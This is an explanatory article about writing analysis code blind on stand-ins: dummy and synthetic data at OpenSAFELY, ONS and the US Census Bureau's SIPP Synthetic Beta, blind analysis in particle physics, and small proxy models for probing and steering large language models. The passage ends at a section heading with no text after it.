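# Dummy data and small proxy models for developing analysis code blind

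## Why analysts write code before they may see the data or model

Working blind means writing analysis code without seeing the data or model it will finally run on. This is common where a statistics office, health service or company holds data or a model that outsiders want to study but may not handle. The outsiders develop their code on a stand-in. The custodian, the organization that holds the original, then runs the finished code and returns the results. Economists and epidemiologists work this way with confidential records. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, do something similar with language models too large for their own machines.

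Take a biologist with a laptop and a file of beak measurements from penguins whose species she does not know. Another lab has tables of beak sizes and species that would settle the matter, but may not share them. It sends her three tables with the same file names and columns, filled with random values. She writes a script that learns to tell species from beak length and depth, runs it on the random tables and gets an accuracy of 0.427. She sends the script back. The lab puts its real tables where the random ones were and runs the script again, unchanged. The accuracy is now 0.950, and the biologist receives a predicted species for each of her own birds without having seen a row of the data behind the prediction. The case comes from the DataLad Handbook's *Collaborations on sensitive data with remote analyses*, part of the manual for a tool that tracks versions of research data. (The penguin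 data are in fact public; the handbook only pretends that they are secret.)

The biologist's script scored 0.427 on random tables in which beak size has nothing to do with species, so any classifier could only guess among the three kinds of penguin. If she had scrambled the species labels by mistake, the script would have scored about the same. She learned from the trial run that the script finds its files, reads the right columns and writes its output, but not whether the analysis was sound.

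### The five steps

Nearly every arrangement of this kind, for records or for models, follows the same course:

1. The analyst gets a stand-in, which may be a fake dataset or a small model.
2. She writes her code against it.
3. She tests the code on her own machine until it runs from start to finish.
4. She submits it to the custodian, who may read it first.
5. The custodian runs it on the real thing and returns the results, after checking them for confidential information.

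Custodians differ in how strict they make the last step. At OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on NHS patient records, at least two trained people read every output before it leaves the secure environment (Bennett Institute, 2025).

A mistake not caught by step three appears on the custodian's machine, where the analyst cannot see the row that caused it. Someone on the custodian's side then has to debug a stranger's code. The DataLad Handbook therefore advises data owners, in their own interest, to document value ranges and the codes that mark missing data, and to share their own analysis scripts if possible. The number of mistakes that get this far depends mostly on which features the stand-in shares with the real data or model.

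### What a stand-in can reproduce

A stand-in can have the same file names, column names and data types as the real data or, for a model, the same layer names and array shapes. Code that tries to read a column called "birth_date" when the file has "dob" fails immediately on such a stand-in, and the analyst fixes it in a minute.

Dummy data can also have the same range of values as the real data, including the dirty ones. Real files contain ages of 104, discharge dates earlier than admission dates, and numbers such as −9 that mean "refused to answer". Code that mishandles these values often still runs but produces a wrong result.

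The relationships between variables, such as pay rising with age or beak size varying by species, are the hardest thing to imitate in dummy data, and they are usually what the study is about.

Statisticians call the degree to which dummy data resemble the real data fidelity. In a working paper, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) proposed a six-level fidelity scale and gave each level a use and a disclosure risk, the risk that someone learns a real person's details from the file. A *structural* dataset keeps only the format and data types, is suitable for very basic code testing and carries no disclosure risk. A *valid* dataset adds sensible ranges and plausible combinations within each record (ONS's example is "no employed infants"), and should also introduce missing-value codes, errors and inconsistencies. A data owner can make both from documentation alone. The third level, *plausible*,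 and those above it require the real records, because each column follows its observed distribution. *Multivariate plausible* data also loosely preserve some relationships between columns, and *multivariate detailed* data preserve them down to small areas and households. A *replica* preserves the joint distributions and the patterns of missing data, and analysts could use it in place of the original.

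The invented records below show three of the six levels. In this imaginary file −9 stands for "does not apply".

| Level | Age | Status | Weekly pay (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 2 | employed | 310 |
| Structural | 58 | retired | 2,940 |
| Structural | 91 | in school | 15 |
| Valid | 19 | employed | 1,900 |
| Valid | 47 | employed | 120 |
| Valid | 73 | retired | −9 |
| Multivariate plausible | 19 | employed | 290 |
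| Multivariate plausible | 47 | employed | 710 |
| Multivariate plausible | 73 | retired | −9 |

Suppose an analyst computes average pay and forgets to exclude values coded −9. On the structural records the mistake has no effect, because the code never occurs there. On the valid records the average comes out at £670 instead of £1,010. The program does not crash, and because the pay figures are arbitrary, £670 looks no odder than £1,010. She will catch the error if she lists the lowest value in the column. On the multivariate records she gets £330 instead of £500, and someone who knows roughly what people earn might notice. If she has coded age backwards, she can detect it only on the multivariate records, where pay is built to rise with age, because any such pattern in the other records is due to chance.

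A single file can also mix levels from column to column. ONS built a prototype from the Labour Force Survey, which covers around 37,000 households a quarter, so that new researchers could test code before their first trip to the secure laboratory. The prototype drew each person's small census area uniformly from a public list, but sampled age bands from the real data and then drew exact ages from a statistical model fitted to them. ONS aimed to keep national totals and a few simple dependencies, such as income only for people in work. Code comparing regions would therefore run on this file, but its results would be meaningless. ONS expected only that code developed on the file would "broadly" work on the real survey.

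The names for these kinds of data are unsettled, as *Four checks for low-fidelity synthetic data* notes. ONS reserves "synthetic" for its two lowest levels and calls the rest "synthetically-augmented". The ONS Data Science Campus' *Synthesising the linked 2011 Census and deaths dataset while preserving its confidentiality* uses "mock" or "dummy" for data that keep the structure of the real data but none of the statistics. The second usage is more practical because it separates dummy data, which are random values in the right columns, from synthetic data, which come from a statistical model fitted to the real records.

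A custodian cannot simply release the highest-fidelity version, because the risk of disclosure rises with fidelity. ONS warns that a file that preserves fine-grained joint distributions is likely to reproduce whole real records, even when a model generated every row. Sometimes even the range of values reveals too much, as with dates of birth in a study that follows the same people for years.

### Confidentiality, and protection from one's own wishes

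Confidentiality is the obvious reason to work blind. Even without names, medical records can identify a patient through an unusual combination of dates and diagnoses. Stand-ins also save time. *Not real*, a cost-benefit study from the UK Data Service, found that quick and cheap low-fidelity data can shorten waits and reduce the load on secure computing systems.

Writing code blind also guards against bias, which is a risk even when every record is public. An analyst who sees results while she is still deciding how to do the analysis can make choices that favour the answer she wants, often without noticing. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes an experimenter whose result disagrees with theory, who looks for a bug, finds one, and keeps fixing bugs until the result agrees, then stops looking.

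Physicists guard against this with blind analysis, in which they fix their methods on simulated data, or on real data with the answer masked, before anyone sees the result. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early case, published in 1933. Dunnington was measuring the charge-to-mass ratio of the electron. He had his machinist choose a crucial angle of around 340 degrees, and measured the angle accurately only when the rest of the analysis was complete.

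The Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab, which measures the magnetism of a heavier relative of the electron, hid its result from its own analysts in two ways. The master clock ran at a secret rate between 39.997 and 39.999 megahertz instead of the nominal 40, and each of five analysis teams worked with its own unknown software offset, according to *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026). Physicists outside the collaboration set the clock. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025) adds that the teams compared results under a common offset shortly before the clock's true rate was revealed, and that two of seven analyses corrected small faults. While the rate was still secret, nobody could know whether a correction moved the result towards theory or away from it. The collaboration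 revealed the rate only once everything was "complete and frozen".

The physicists could see almost all of their real data, including faulty readings, but not the answer. An analyst of confidential records sees none of the data, which gives her the same protection but leaves more bugs undetected. The Bennett Institute says one advantage of dummy data is that they discourage mid-study changes of course. That is plausible until the first real run. Once results come back and the custodian accepts a revised script, the analyst can tune her choices to the answer like anyone else, unless somebody limits or records the resubmissions.

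### What there is to study inside a language model

When analysts study a language model instead of records, their code reads and changes numbers inside the model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from the old ones using the model's weights, billions of values that are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. The numbers computed along the way are called activations, and they change with the input. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

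A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. A linear probe computes *w·h + b*, where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. A high value means "yes". The researcher fits *w* and *b* on examples whose labels she knows, such as honest and deceptive statements. This can work because, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) reports, a large body of evidence suggests that language models represent many features as directions in the space of activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that layer, but not whether the model uses it.

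Steering helps test whether a direction in a model's activations causes a behaviour or merely accompanies it. The researcher adds a chosen vector *v*, scaled by a factor *α*, so that the next layer receives *h + αv* instead of *h*. A common way to get *v* is to take the average activation over examples that have a trait and subtract the average over examples that lack it. If the model's behaviour changes as expected, the direction probably has a causal role. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls this one of the most direct tests of causality. The test is not dependable, however, because the effect can vary substantially with the concept, prompt wording, dataset and layer, according to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026). A steering vector that does nothing is therefore weak evidence that the feature is absent.

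Researchers use activation patching to find where in a model a particular computation happens. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) describes a version in which the researcher prepares two inputs that differ in one controlled respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Poland is". She runs the model on the second input but replaces its activations at one layer with those from the first. If the answer switches from Warsaw to Paris, that layer carries information that affects the answer. She repeats this for every layer.

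Interventions can be very small. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion weights. Setting three numbers in a middle layer to a fixed value makes the model continue "The truth is the" with "lie" rather than "truth".

### Why the small model is at hand and the large one is not

These methods require access to the model itself, because an ordinary chat window or commercial interface returns text but not activations. If a model is open-weight, its developer has published the weights, and anyone with the hardware can run it and inspect its activations. Most of the leading AI companies' best systems are closed-weight, meaning the company keeps the weights private.

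Outside auditors of closed models mostly get what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls black-box access, which means they see only outputs. White-box access would include the full activations, the weights and the architecture. In January 2026 the paper described access to internals as "currently highly limited", and even black-box access often depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes graded access and places full activations at the third, more experimental level. Companies have since promised more access. In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, an outside team working within the company. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the details of such evaluators' access were still being worked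 out.

Even when a large model's weights are published, not everyone can run it. At the usual 16-bit precision, each weight takes two bytes, so a model with 530 billion weights needs about one terabyte of graphics memory, as Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out. Loading it takes at least fourteen high-end cards with 80 gigabytes each. A model with eight billion weights needs 16 gigabytes and fits on one card.

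The researcher develops her experiment on a small open model, the proxy, and hopes to run it on the large model she wants to study, the target. She can send the experiment to a shared service for some large open models (NNsight and NDIF). For a closed model, she depends on the company as custodian. If the proxy and target belong to the same family, their layers usually have the same names and much of the code carries over. The target normally has more layers and longer lists of activations, so a probe fitted on the proxy has the wrong length and she must refit it on the target. She also needs experiments on both models to learn whether they represent deception in a similar way or at a comparable depth, because she can't infer this from matching names and shapes.

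## OpenSAFELY: random dummy data for NHS patient records

The dummy data on OpenSAFELY contain almost no information about real patients. The platform runs inside the data centres of TPP and EMIS, two companies that supply record systems to GPs. It covers the GP records of more than 99% of the population of England, along with hospital admissions, death records and disease registries. In a typical secure research environment, a researcher can log in to a remote desktop and look through the dataset she is analysing. On OpenSAFELY she can't open the database or the dataset her code extracts from it, as Nab, Schaffer and colleagues explain in *OpenSAFELY* (2024). She writes her code using dummy data about invented patients, and sees only the tables, graphs and model estimates it produces when it runs on the real records.

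### From query to released table

Suppose an epidemiologist wants to know how often adults with asthma went into hospital in 2022, region by region. (The study is invented, but the steps are the platform's.)

She starts with a dataset definition, a short script in the platform's query language, ehrQL. It defines who belongs in the study and which facts to extract about each person. GPs record diagnoses in a coding system called SNOMED CT, which gives each condition a long number. To find people with asthma, she needs a codelist, a file of all the clinical codes that count as asthma.

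The extracted dataset always has one row per patient. In an example from the Bennett Institute's *How (and why) we work with patient-level data in OpenSAFELY* (2026), a patient with three prescriptions for atorvastatin, a statin, has three rows in the underlying table. The researcher has to reduce these to single values, such as the first date, the last date and the number of prescriptions. The one-row rule limits how much sensitive data leaves the main database and requires researchers to decide in advance which facts they need. The epidemiologist chooses each patient's age, region, number of admissions in 2022 and, for patients who left their GP practice, the date they left.

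Next she writes an analysis script, here in R, and lists her steps, which OpenSAFELY calls actions, in a file called project.yaml. Her first action extracts the dataset and her second runs the script. She also has to label every output by sensitivity. The extracted dataset is "highly sensitive", so no researcher can open it. The table of admission rates is "moderately sensitive", so she may view it inside the secure environment.

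The first action runs this command:

```
ehrql:v1 generate-dataset analysis/dataset_definition.py --output output/dataset.csv.gz
```

The same command produces a file of dummy patients on the researcher's laptop and a file of real ones in the data centre. The file has the same name and folder in both cases, so the R script can read either one. The researcher changes nothing between the trial run and the real run, so she can't introduce a mistake while switching over.

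The software is also the same in both places, because each action runs in a Docker image, a packaged copy of a programming language and its libraries. This prevents a common kind of failure. Nab and colleagues cite a study of more than 2,000 published research projects in which 74% of the R files stopped with an error when someone else ran them. According to OpenSAFELY's *The project pipeline*, one small remaining difference is that the columns may come in a different order in the real data. A script that selects the third column by position can therefore read the wrong variable, so researchers should refer to columns by name.

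When the epidemiologist uploads her code to GitHub, GitHub reruns the whole pipeline on dummy data and checks that her codelists are up to date. She then selects her actions on OpenSAFELY's jobs site and submits them. A server in the data centre copies her code into an empty temporary directory, runs it, saves the outputs she declared and deletes the directory.

She reads the resulting table in Airlock, a viewer inside the secure environment. Output checkers must approve the table before she can take it out. Even then, she may share it only with close collaborators. Publishing it requires approval from NHS England, according to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*.

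### How the generator makes its patients

ehrQL builds the dummy patients from the query itself. OpenSAFELY's *How ehrQL generates dummy data* describes the procedure, which runs roughly like this:

1. ehrQL finds the tables and columns that the query uses. If the query uses the date and code of clinical events but not their numeric value, the dummy events table has only dates and codes.
2. It generates a large batch of patients. All of them have a date of birth and some have a date of death.
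3. For each table it generates a varying number of rows per patient, with every event dated after birth and before death. If the query contains a list of codes, the dummy events use codes from that list instead of random characters.
4. It runs the query on these tables and keeps the patients who fit the study population.
5. If too few patients fit, it generates another batch. It stops when it has enough patients or when 60 seconds have passed, and returns whatever it has by then.

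OpenSAFELY generates ten dummy patients by default. A researcher can request 1,000 with one extra line of code, and she can raise the time limit if the generator finds too few matches for a complicated query. The generator derives its random values from a fixed number, called a seed, so the same query produces the same patients every time. If her table changes between two trial runs, she knows her edits caused it.

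Without the borrowed codes in step 3, hardly any dummy patients would have asthma, because a random number almost never matches a code on her list. Step 4 would then return an almost empty dataset. The drawback of borrowing the codes is that the dummy data match whatever she wrote, including her mistakes.

OpenSAFELY's earlier system required the researcher to declare what she expected each variable to look like, then drew random values to match. In an example from OpenSAFELY's *Dummy data and expectations*, 20% of patients have the lung disease COPD. By default, dates ran from 1900 to the present and became exponentially more frequent. Ages could follow the UK distribution published by the Office for National Statistics. But the system drew each variable independently, so a five-year-old dummy patient was as likely to have COPD as a pensioner, and a diagnosis could come after the patient's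 death.

Each column could therefore look realistic if the researcher guessed well. With ehrQL, researchers lose that realism because the generator has no information about how common COPD is. In return, they get dates of birth, illness and death that fit together for each patient, and a trial run that tests the query as well as the analysis script. The old system took its values from the researcher's declarations, so they were little help in checking whether her query would find the right people.

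### Bringing one's own dummy data

Researchers can supply their own finished dataset, or a set of tables that stand in for the database, instead of using the generator's patients.

| Dummy data | Does the trial run test the query? | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset generated by ehrQL | Yes, but on values taken from the query | Checking that everything runs |
| Researcher's own dataset | No | Analysis scripts that need realistic values |
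| Researcher's own tables | Yes | Checking that the query selects the right patients |

If a researcher supplies a finished dataset, ehrQL checks its column names, data types and categories, then uses it in place of the query's output. This helps when the analysis needs patterns that random data lack. The epidemiologist could invent 1,000 patients whose admissions rise by a known amount with each year of age, and see whether her statistical model recovers that amount. But this test would not reveal a mistake in her query, because the query never runs on the invented patients.

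To test the query she needs her own tables. OpenSAFELY's *Provide dummy tables* demonstrates this with a deliberate mistake. The query should extract people aged 18 to 80 who live in the City of London, which has the area code E02000001. It selects their addresses like this:

```
addresses.where((addresses.msoa_code == "E02000001").is_not_null())
```

The comparison inside the brackets gives "true" for an address in the City, "false" for an address anywhere else, and a blank where the area is missing. The last part, `is_not_null()`, accepts both "true" and "false" and rejects only blanks, so the query includes people from every part of the country.

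The query appears correct on generated data because it contains a single area code, so ehrQL gives every dummy address either that code or none. All ten patients in the output live in the City, as the researcher intended. The tutorial then builds a second set of tables, with four area codes, people of all ages and some people with no address. The same query run on these tables also returns residents of the other three areas. Once the researcher deletes `.is_not_null()`, it returns only City residents.

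A careful researcher could also catch this bug on the real data by listing the area codes in her dataset. But if the query didn't extract the area, she would have no codes to list, and she would label a study of England as a study of the City of London.

It's unclear how many researchers test their queries this way. Okafor (2025), in *Understanding ehrQL Feature Usage in OpenSAFELY for Health Research*, searched about 65 code repositories for a term that indicates use of ehrQL's built-in testing feature. The term appeared 17 times in 301 files, and she concluded that testing is probably not widespread yet. Her count would miss anyone who edits dummy tables on a laptop and never uploads them, so testing may be more common than it suggests.

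ehrQL's developers test their own software heavily. Version 1 came with 2,399 tests, which they run at every change, according to Bennett Institute's *How we test ehrQL* (2023). These tests make it less likely that ehrQL misinterprets a query. They can't help a researcher whose query is valid but doesn't mean what she thinks it means.

### Bugs that random patients hide

Every dummy patient registers with one GP practice at birth and never leaves. In the generated registrations table, the end date is always empty.

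Patients can leave the database when they change practice, and their later admissions may then go uncounted. In the asthma study, the epidemiologist should therefore follow each patient until the day they leave their practice or until 31 December 2022, whichever comes first. Suppose her script mistakenly takes the later date.

| Patient | Date of leaving | Follow-up ends (correct script) | Follow-up ends (faulty script) |
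|---|---|---|---|
| Any dummy patient | none | 31 December | 31 December |
| A real patient who moves | 1 July | 1 July | 31 December |

Each dummy patient has only one date, so choosing the "earlier" or "later" one gives the same result. The faulty script therefore produces the same table as the correct one, however many patients she generates.

Suppose the script then runs on 1,000 real patients. One hundred leave on 1 July, the rest are still registered today, and nobody dies. The correct follow-up is 900 full years plus 100 half-years, or 950 years, but the faulty script counts 1,000. If the records show 190 admissions, the true rate is 0.20 per patient per year and the script reports 0.19. The job succeeds, the output checkers find nothing that identifies anyone, and no reader would find 0.19 strange.

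She can't get around this by asking the generator for patients who move. ehrQL lets researchers put extra conditions on the dummy population, but OpenSAFELY warns that these cannot override the generator's built-in simplifications, and a condition the generator can't meet yields no patients. She can instead save the generated tables to her computer, type a few leaving dates into the registrations file and run the query on the edited version. This takes minutes, but she has to think of doing it. OpenSAFELY publishes a list of the simplifications, so she could add by hand a patient who breaks each one that affects her study.

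Many of the simplifications concern dates. Dummy records never include an event dated before the patient's birth, but real records sometimes do, usually because somebody mistyped a date. A script that calculates age at diagnosis will produce a negative number, and it may put that patient in the youngest age group without warning. Real records also contain a body mass index of 200 and the occasional pregnant patient over 80, according to the Bennett Institute's *Messy Data to Meaningful Insights*. One person in five has no ethnicity recorded by the GP.

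OpenSAFELY's generator used to produce some hospital patients who were discharged before they were admitted, and a workshop exercise had participants generate about 30 patients and notice this. OpenSAFELY's *Context added to dummy data generation for several tables in ehrQL* reports that the developers later changed the generator so that discharge always follows admission. Dummy stays now have sensible lengths, which makes most scripts easier to write. But researchers no longer have to handle stays of negative length when developing their scripts, and such stays can also occur in the real records.

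Random codes cause the opposite problem by making a correct script look broken. ehrQL takes codes from the query only if the query filters on them. If the query just extracts a code, such as the cause of death, the generator fills the column with random characters. Suppose a script counts deaths from heart failure by looking for the International Classification of Diseases codes I50, I500, I501 and I509. On the dummy data it finds none in any region. It would also find none if the researcher had mistyped all four codes, so she can't tell from the trial run whether they are correct. Random SNOMED codes cause the same problem because, as OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* notes, they have the right format but may not stand for any condition. The remedy in both cases is to supply tables containing real codes.

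### When the code fails on real records

The public learns little about a failed job. OpenSAFELY's *Job request* shows three actions that failed within three minutes and twenty seconds, each marked "Job exited with an error". The page also gives the list of actions and the exact version of the code. If an action fails, those that need its output don't start.

The researcher can also read each job's log in Airlock. The log contains the messages her script printed while it ran, including any error that stopped it. She normally can't take it out of the secure environment, and since December 2025 she has been able to see only the last 10 kilobytes, typically a few hundred lines. OpenSAFELY's *Truncated viewing of log files* (2025) explains that the limit exists because a script might accidentally print a few rows of patient data into the log. Support staff can give her access to the full log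 in exceptional cases.

She also cannot inspect the real data by printing its top ten rows, which is the first thing most programmers try. OpenSAFELY's *Log File Security Policy* allows such commands only on dummy data, and researchers must remove them before uploading their code. If OpenSAFELY finds one in a project, it discusses with the researchers whether they have breached their agreement.

She asks for counts instead of looking at rows. If the script crashes while sorting patients into age groups, she can add an action that counts missing ages, negative ages and ages above 110, submit it, and read the three numbers in Airlock. The Bennett Institute recommends planning such checks before the main analysis. It advises researchers to check what share of each variable is missing and whether that share differs between groups of patients. It also suggests looking at medians, ranges and histograms,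 cross-tabulating variables that should be related, and watching for sudden jumps over time, which may mean that GPs changed how they record something. Where possible, researchers should also settle cleaning rules, such as an upper age limit, before they see real results, according to the institute.

These checks would reveal the body mass index of 200 and the events before birth. They would probably miss the faulty follow-up dates, because a rate of 0.19 is plausible and every column in the dataset is correct. Somebody has to read the script, or run it on data for a patient who moves, to find that bug.

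There appears to be no published figure for how often OpenSAFELY jobs fail or how often researchers resubmit them, but the platform's public *Event log* of every request gives some idea. It lists 25 requests between 4 and 12 September 2025, of which 11 failed, 13 succeeded and one was still running. A team studying winter pressures in general practice submitted a request with 68 jobs on the morning of 4 September, and it failed after one job had finished. That evening the team tried one job alone, which also failed. The next afternoon one job succeeded, and a few hours later all 62 jobs in a new request succeeded. A list from June 2026 shows only one failure among ten requests, in a study of pregnancy records that ran successfully later the same day.

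Both samples are too small to give a failure rate. They also don't include the causes of the failures, so nobody can tell how many better dummy data would have prevented. A job with a hidden bug, like the one in the asthma study, counts as a success.

Researchers could keep adjusting an analysis until they like the answer. OpenSAFELY doesn't stop them from resubmitting, but it records every run together with the code. Nab and colleagues expect this to discourage people from testing one hypothesis after another on the same data. This deterrent is delayed because researchers may keep their code private for up to a year after they first run it on real records.

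### Why OpenSAFELY does not fit the generator to the records

Because the dummy patients are random, an epidemiologist can't use them to learn whether a region has enough asthma patients to study, or whether admissions rise with age. Nab and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and add that writing code and solving problems can take longer when nobody can look at the real data.

Their main reason for accepting these costs is privacy. Unlike synthetic data, OpenSAFELY's dummy data can't reveal anything about real patients, because the generator never uses their records. Code that researchers develop on the dummy data can't either. In other secure environments, somebody has to check each script for patient information before it may leave. Researchers write OpenSAFELY scripts outside the secure environment, so they can publish them without that check, and anyone can rerun the whole analysis on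 dummy patients. All 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers that Nab and colleagues found in January 2024 had public code, compared with fewer than 0.5% in medical research generally. Since OpenSAFELY requires researchers to publish their code, the figure shows that the requirement is workable, not that researchers became keener to share. Meeting the requirement would be much harder if every script needed a manual check.

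Another reason given in OpenSAFELY's description of the generator is that the distribution of a condition or treatment among patients can itself be a research question. A generator that reproduced how statin prescriptions vary with age would show every user a result before anyone had studied it properly. Users could then shape their hypotheses around it and lose much of the benefit of working blind.

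These reasons only justify leaving out real distributions and correlations. We can know that people change GPs and that some records contain dates before birth without opening a patient's record, and OpenSAFELY publishes such warnings itself. A generator could end one registration in ten and give a few patients an impossible date without using any real data, much as the Office for National Statistics proposes for its "valid" level of fidelity.

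OpenSAFELY keeps the dates clean because most scripts are easier to develop when dummy patients don't have negative ages. That is sensible for a first draft, but an optional mode that generates messy data would be more useful for the last test before submission, without reducing privacy. Researchers who want to test their code on a patient who moves currently have to add one to the tables themselves.

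## The SIPP Synthetic Beta: modelled data checked against confidential records

The US Census Bureau took the opposite approach from OpenSAFELY by fitting statistical models to confidential records on income and benefits. It gives researchers the SIPP Synthetic Beta, a file of values drawn from those models. Pay rises with education in this file, as it does in the real records. Economists can develop their analysis on the file and then ask the Bureau to run the finished code on the confidential records. Two Bureau economists have run hundreds of calculations on both the synthetic and confidential data and published the differences, so we know more about how reliable this file is than we do for most other stand-ins.

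### What the file links and how the Bureau models it

The Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) follows groups of American households, called panels, for several years. According to the Census Bureau's *Synthetic SIPP Data*, the Bureau linked the respondents of nine panels, dating from 1984 to 2008, to their W-2 forms, on which employers report pay to the tax authority, and to Social Security records of retirement and disability benefits. The resulting confidential file, called the Gold Standard File, covers about 783,000 people. For many of them, it shows both the earnings they reported to an interviewer and the earnings their employer reported.

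The Bureau replaces the real values one variable at a time. With only sex, education and earnings in the file, the procedure would go like this:

1. Draw a sex for each record from the distribution in the real data.
2. Fit a model on the real data that predicts education from sex. Feed it the synthetic sex and draw an education.
3. Fit a model on the real data that predicts earnings from sex and education. Feed it both synthetic values and draw the earnings.

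Each step draws at random from the range of values that are likely under the model. If it used the model's best prediction instead, all women with the same degree would earn the same amount. The real file has far more variables, and for each one the Bureau had to choose a type of model, the permitted values and the other variables that help predict it. It modelled earnings separately for each year, with the previous year's earnings as one predictor. *A Penny Synthesized Is a Penny Earned* (Stanley and Totty, 2024) explains that the Bureau has kept many other details secret so that nobody can work back to the original records.

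### Why there are several copies, and how to combine them

If the Bureau repeated its random draws, an economist would get a slightly different estimate. The Bureau therefore issues four synthetic copies of the file. The economist runs her analysis on each copy and averages the four estimates. The spread between them shows how much the random draws affect her results.

She also needs a standard error for the average. Let *m* be the number of copies, *W* the average of the squared standard errors from the separate copies, and *B* the variance of the estimates between copies. For partially synthetic data, the National Academies' *A Roadmap for Disclosure Avoidance* (2024) gives the variance of the averaged estimate as

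*T = W + B/m*

*W* is the ordinary uncertainty from surveying only some people. *B/m* is the uncertainty added by the random draws, and it shrinks as the number of copies grows.

Suppose she estimates how much more graduates earn per week than other workers, and gets these (invented) results:

| Copy | Estimated gap ($) | Standard error ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 | 6 |
| 2 | 200 | 6 |
| 3 | 200 | 6 |
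| 4 | 206 | 6 |

The average is $200 and *W* is 36. The squared distances from the average add up to 72, and dividing by three gives *B* = 24. So *T* = 36 + 24/4 = 42, the standard error is about $6.50, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $187 to $213. If she had used only the first copy, she would have reported an interval of $182 to $206, which makes no allowance for variation between the draws.

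The National Academies gives a different formula, *T = (1 + 1/m)B − W*, for "fully synthetic" data. It is easy to choose this one by mistake, because *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta v7.0* calls the current version fully synthetic, since the Bureau modelled every value in it. *The Creation and Use of the SIPP Synthetic Beta* (2013) called an earlier version partially synthetic. But in the older sense described in *Fully Synthetic Data for Complex Surveys* (2023), an agency making fully synthetic data draws a new sample of people from the list used for the survey, then fills in all their answers from models. The Census Bureau kept the people already in the survey and replaced their values, so the first formula is the natural one. The second would also be unreliable with only four copies. In the example it gives a variance of 1.25 × 24 − 36 = −6, which is impossible because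 a variance can't be negative.

Missing answers called for a longer formula in older versions of the file. For version 6.0, the Bureau first filled the gaps in the confidential data four times, with different plausible values each time. It then made four synthetic copies of each completed file, or 16 in all. Copies of the same completed file share the same guesses about the missing answers, so an economist who treats all 16 as independent will understate her uncertainty. The statistician Jerome Reiter published a rule for this situation in 2004:

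*T = W + (1 + 1/M)G − b/R*

Here *M* is the number of completed files and *R* the number of synthetic copies of each. *G* is the variance between the averages of the four groups, and *b* is the typical variance between copies within a group. The group averages differ partly because of noise from the synthetic draws, and subtracting the last term keeps that noise from being overcounted. With *W* = 36, *G* = 18 and *b* = 24, *T* is 36 + 22.5 − 6 = 52.5 and the standard error is about $7.20. Treating the 16 copies as independent would give about $6.20.

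In version 7.0, released in December 2018, the Bureau stopped filling in missing answers. It treats "missing" as one more value that a model can draw, and makes all four copies from a single incomplete file. The copies no longer fall into groups, so the short formula, *W + B/m*, is enough for an economist who leaves out records with missing answers. If she fills in the answers herself, she has to add the uncertainty of her own guesses. Stanley and Totty cite Reiter's 2004 paper for their calculations on version 7.0, but the two quantities they describe, the variance across the four copies and the average variance within them, are those of the short formula.

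### Getting a result from the confidential file

From around 2007 until 2022, researchers reached the synthetic data through a server at Cornell University. The economist Lars Vilhuber helped to set up the server and maintained it until it closed, when it had about 300 registered users. Vilhuber (2024) recalls in *Using containers for analysis validation at scale* that users prepared their analyses on a remote desktop and then notified Census staff, who moved the code to a secure system and ran it on the confidential data. This second run is called the validation run. Under an early form, the Census Bureau's *Application to use the SIPP Synthetic BETA File*, users could not download even the synthetic file.

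The Census Bureau's *Guidelines for Requesting Results of Analysis on the Confidential Data*, written for version 6.0, dealt mostly with the problems of running someone else's program. The guidelines asked for SAS or Stata code that had already run without error on the synthetic copies, with the logs to prove it. One file had to launch all the others. The names and locations of the input and output files had to be at the very top, because those should be the only lines a Census employee needed to edit. Researchers were told not to expect that employee to debug anything.

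The guidelines also warned of two ways that code that worked on the synthetic data could fail on the confidential data. Each synthetic file had two numbers in its name, one for the completed file and one for the copy, but the confidential files had only the first, so a program that looked for both would stop. Also, a statistical routine that searches for a best fit step by step might find one on the synthetic data but not on the real data, so the program had to be able to carry on if that happened.

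Before releasing results, the Bureau checked them for confidential information. Researchers had to leave out the minimum and maximum of every variable, since a maximum income is one person's income. They also had to round most estimates to three significant digits and aim to base every number on at least ten people. A group with eleven people in the synthetic file might have eight in the real one, so a table could look safe to the researcher and still fail the check.

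Many programs broke anyway. Vilhuber found that some authors had typed intermediate results from the synthetic data into their code instead of having the program calculate them. Such a program can run without errors on the real data and still use a number from the synthetic data. Stanley and Totty, in *Synthetic Data and Social Science Research*, blame the failures on missing add-on packages and conflicting software versions. OpenSAFELY avoids these problems by running the same packaged software on both the dummy data and the real data, and Vilhuber now recommends the same method for validation runs. Validation results at first came back within weeks, but they took much longer after the Bureau introduced new disclosure procedures.

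The Bureau announced its current process in July 2024. A researcher applies with a short project description and a list of variables, and usually gets an answer within five business days. She then downloads the four copies, each three to four gigabytes, through a link that works for 48 hours. Once her code runs on her own computer, she submits it with a memo describing the output she wants. The Bureau handles downloads and submissions twice a month. A simple request with clean code can take as little as seven business days, but the Bureau doesn't guarantee a turnaround time. Validation is free, subject to the Bureau's resources, and the Bureau limits how much output it validates for each project.

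The Bureau's page, last revised in July 2025, still offers version 7.0 on these terms, with employment and benefit records that end in 2014. The Bureau strongly urges researchers not to publish results from the synthetic file without a validation run. Researchers seem to agree, since Vilhuber reports that almost none of the published articles used the synthetic results.

### How often the two files agree

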